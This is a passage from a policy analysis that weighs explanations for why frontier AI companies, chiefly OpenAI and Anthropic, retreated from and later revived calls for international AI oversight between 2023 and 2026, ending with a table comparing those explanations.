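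*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined comments on proposed AI rules and found that civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual firms, which the study interpreted as a division of labour. A company can state what it wants and leave its association to support the case with sources. Something similar may have happened with the Action Plan, where the Frontier Model Forum made a careful argument for working with foreign testing institutes and most of its members left the subject out.

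Some systematic evidence suggests that a company's line of business predicts its position. Carvão and colleagues had a language model assign each Action Plan comment two outlooks from a list of six. The model tended to class frontier labs and internet platforms as "accelerationists", who emphasise speed and see regulation as an obstacle. It more often classed older technology firms that sell to other businesses as advocates of responsible AI. Those firms' customers include banks and hospitals, which must satisfy their own regulators.

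Two models assigned the same outlook about 85% of the time in a trial, so the labels are reasonably stable. But the instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, so any company that used the administration's vocabulary was more likely to be labeled accelerationist, whatever it believed. The comments also come from a single moment, so they can't show whether anyone had changed.

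Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in small technology companies, used the critics' reasoning in its comment. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the firm wanted the federal government to lead on AI but opposed onerous rules that would "make it harder for Little Tech to compete with larger platforms". Sacks made a harsher version of the charge against Anthropic, writing in the autumn of 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

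The self-interest theory can't be tested if calls for regulation and calls for deregulation both count as evidence for it. It has to rule something out, such as a company backing a rule that costs it money now and doesn't hurt its competitors more. Anthropic's record gives mixed results on this test. The government testing it asked for in March 2025 would not have changed much for it, as Jones pointed out, because it had already volunteered a model for such tests. Supporting SB 53 demanded little of it for the same reason. Its quarrel with the White House could have hurt the company, though a reputation for caution may also help it sell to cautious customers.

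OpenAI's 2026 blueprint is a stronger counterexample, because it would have required tests and yearly audits of models the company was selling. But it asked for federal preemption in return. The critics' theory explains the terms of these offers better than it explains why OpenAI improved its offer when it did.

### Different people wrote the policy

Nine people appear on OpenAI's 2023 post, three as authors and six in the acknowledgements. At least five had gone by March 2025:

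- Helen Toner, a member of the board, left in November 2023 after the board had briefly removed Altman.
- Jade Leung, who worked on governance, moved to the UK AISI and became its chief technology officer.
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the authors, left in May 2024 and founded his own company.
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024.
- Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024.

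Altman, Brockman and Zaremba were still at OpenAI, and Anna Makanju had stayed in a different role. OpenAI had meanwhile hired Lehane, whom TechCrunch called a "political veteran" (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025), and he wrote the March submission. Anthropic had hired its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, from the Justice Department. People who had thought about superintelligence for years would understandably write differently from someone whose career was in politics.

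Accounts from former insiders partly support this. When Brundage left, he wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand pressure to make a profit. But that pressure would have affected whoever held the jobs.

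Staff changes may explain part of the shift, because OpenAI lost the most people and its message changed the most. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, who both helped write the 2023 proposal, stayed. Altman also wrote or signed the 2024 article that retreated from it, the 2025 Senate testimony and the 2026 proposals. Anthropic had the same chief executive throughout, and his emphasis changed too.

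Lehane's record is the best evidence against explaining the change by staff departures, because he proposed shutting China out of American AI in 2025 and admitting it to a global body in 2026. Something other than a change of personnel must have altered his position. The departures may still have removed people who would have argued for keeping inspectors, which could help explain why OpenAI revived the aim of international oversight in 2026 without inspection powers.

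### Executives lost faith in international bodies

An executive who sincerely wanted a global agency in 2023 had reason to be disappointed by 2025. Three summits had produced no body with power over developers, and the US and the UK would not sign even the non-binding Paris declaration. Someone who still cared about safety might have concluded that a coalition of allies or a network of testing institutes was the most anyone could achieve.

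Altman's 2024 article can support the reading that companies lost faith in international oversight, since the alternatives he suggested were all easier to set up than an agency like the IAEA. Hassabis also said in Paris that the world's record on climate change was a bad sign. But none of the six companies seems to have given lost faith as its reason, though it would have been a respectable one. The fear Altman described to senators in 2025 was that regulation could go too far, not that it would fail.

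It is also unclear how much faith the companies ever had in international oversight. Even in May 2023, Altman did not insist on a world organisation. Hassabis, who sounded the most pessimistic, kept asking for international rules. Microsoft backed the UN panel just after the US refused to.

The 2026 statements count heavily against this explanation. The prospects for a global agency were worse in 2026 than in 2023, because the US president publicly opposed one and the US has a veto in the Security Council. If pessimism had kept OpenAI quiet, the company should have said even less in 2026. Twenty countries did call in September for states to explore a new institution, but Altman had already made most of his proposals by then.

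### The explanations compared

| Explanation | What it predicts | Timing | Differences between companies | 2026 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 calls were about later systems | Silence until dangerous systems are near, then demands at least as strong | Good for OpenAI's return to the subject in late 2025 | Fits OpenAI and Hassabis; little bearing on the rest | Good on the aim, poor on the weaker powers |
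| Companies follow the government | A change after Trump's election and no open disagreement with him | Good for the tone of 2025, poor for the changes of 2024 | Poor, since all faced the same government | Poor, apart from the leading role for the US |
| DeepSeek | A change after 20 January 2025 and no offer to include China | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Commercial stakes | Support for rules that cost rivals more, resistance to rules on current products | Good for 2024 and 2025 | Good on chips and open models, mixed on safety laws | Mixed, since OpenAI accepted duties on current products |
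| Different people | A change at OpenAI after the departures, and little elsewhere | Partly good | Partly good, but Amodei changed too | Poor, since Altman and Lehane wrote both messages |
| Lost faith in international bodies | Doubts after the summits, and a return only if prospects improve | Partly good | Poor | Poor |

The evidence is not enough to separate some of these explanations. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so anything the companies wrote afterwards could be a response to either event. OpenAI's earlier texts show that its message was already changing, so neither event began the change, but they do not show which event did more to speed it up.

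Political and commercial motives are also hard to tell apart, because the government was a customer, issued permits and could obstruct sales, so pleasing it helped the companies' business. The best evidence that a company could grow without agreeing with the government is Anthropic, which disagreed with the White House about state laws and kept growing.

Outsiders can hardly distinguish a company that sincerely wants later systems regulated from one that wants to protect its current products, because both would support strict rules for AI that does not exist yet and resist them for what they sell. OpenAI's 2026 offer to accept duties on existing models is slight evidence of sincerity. But by then its systems were more capable, Congress was more willing to regulate and the public was more worried, so alarm, calculation or both could have prompted the offer. Internal drafts would be the most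 useful evidence, especially any early version of the March 2025 submission that mentioned an international body and any record of who removed the mention.
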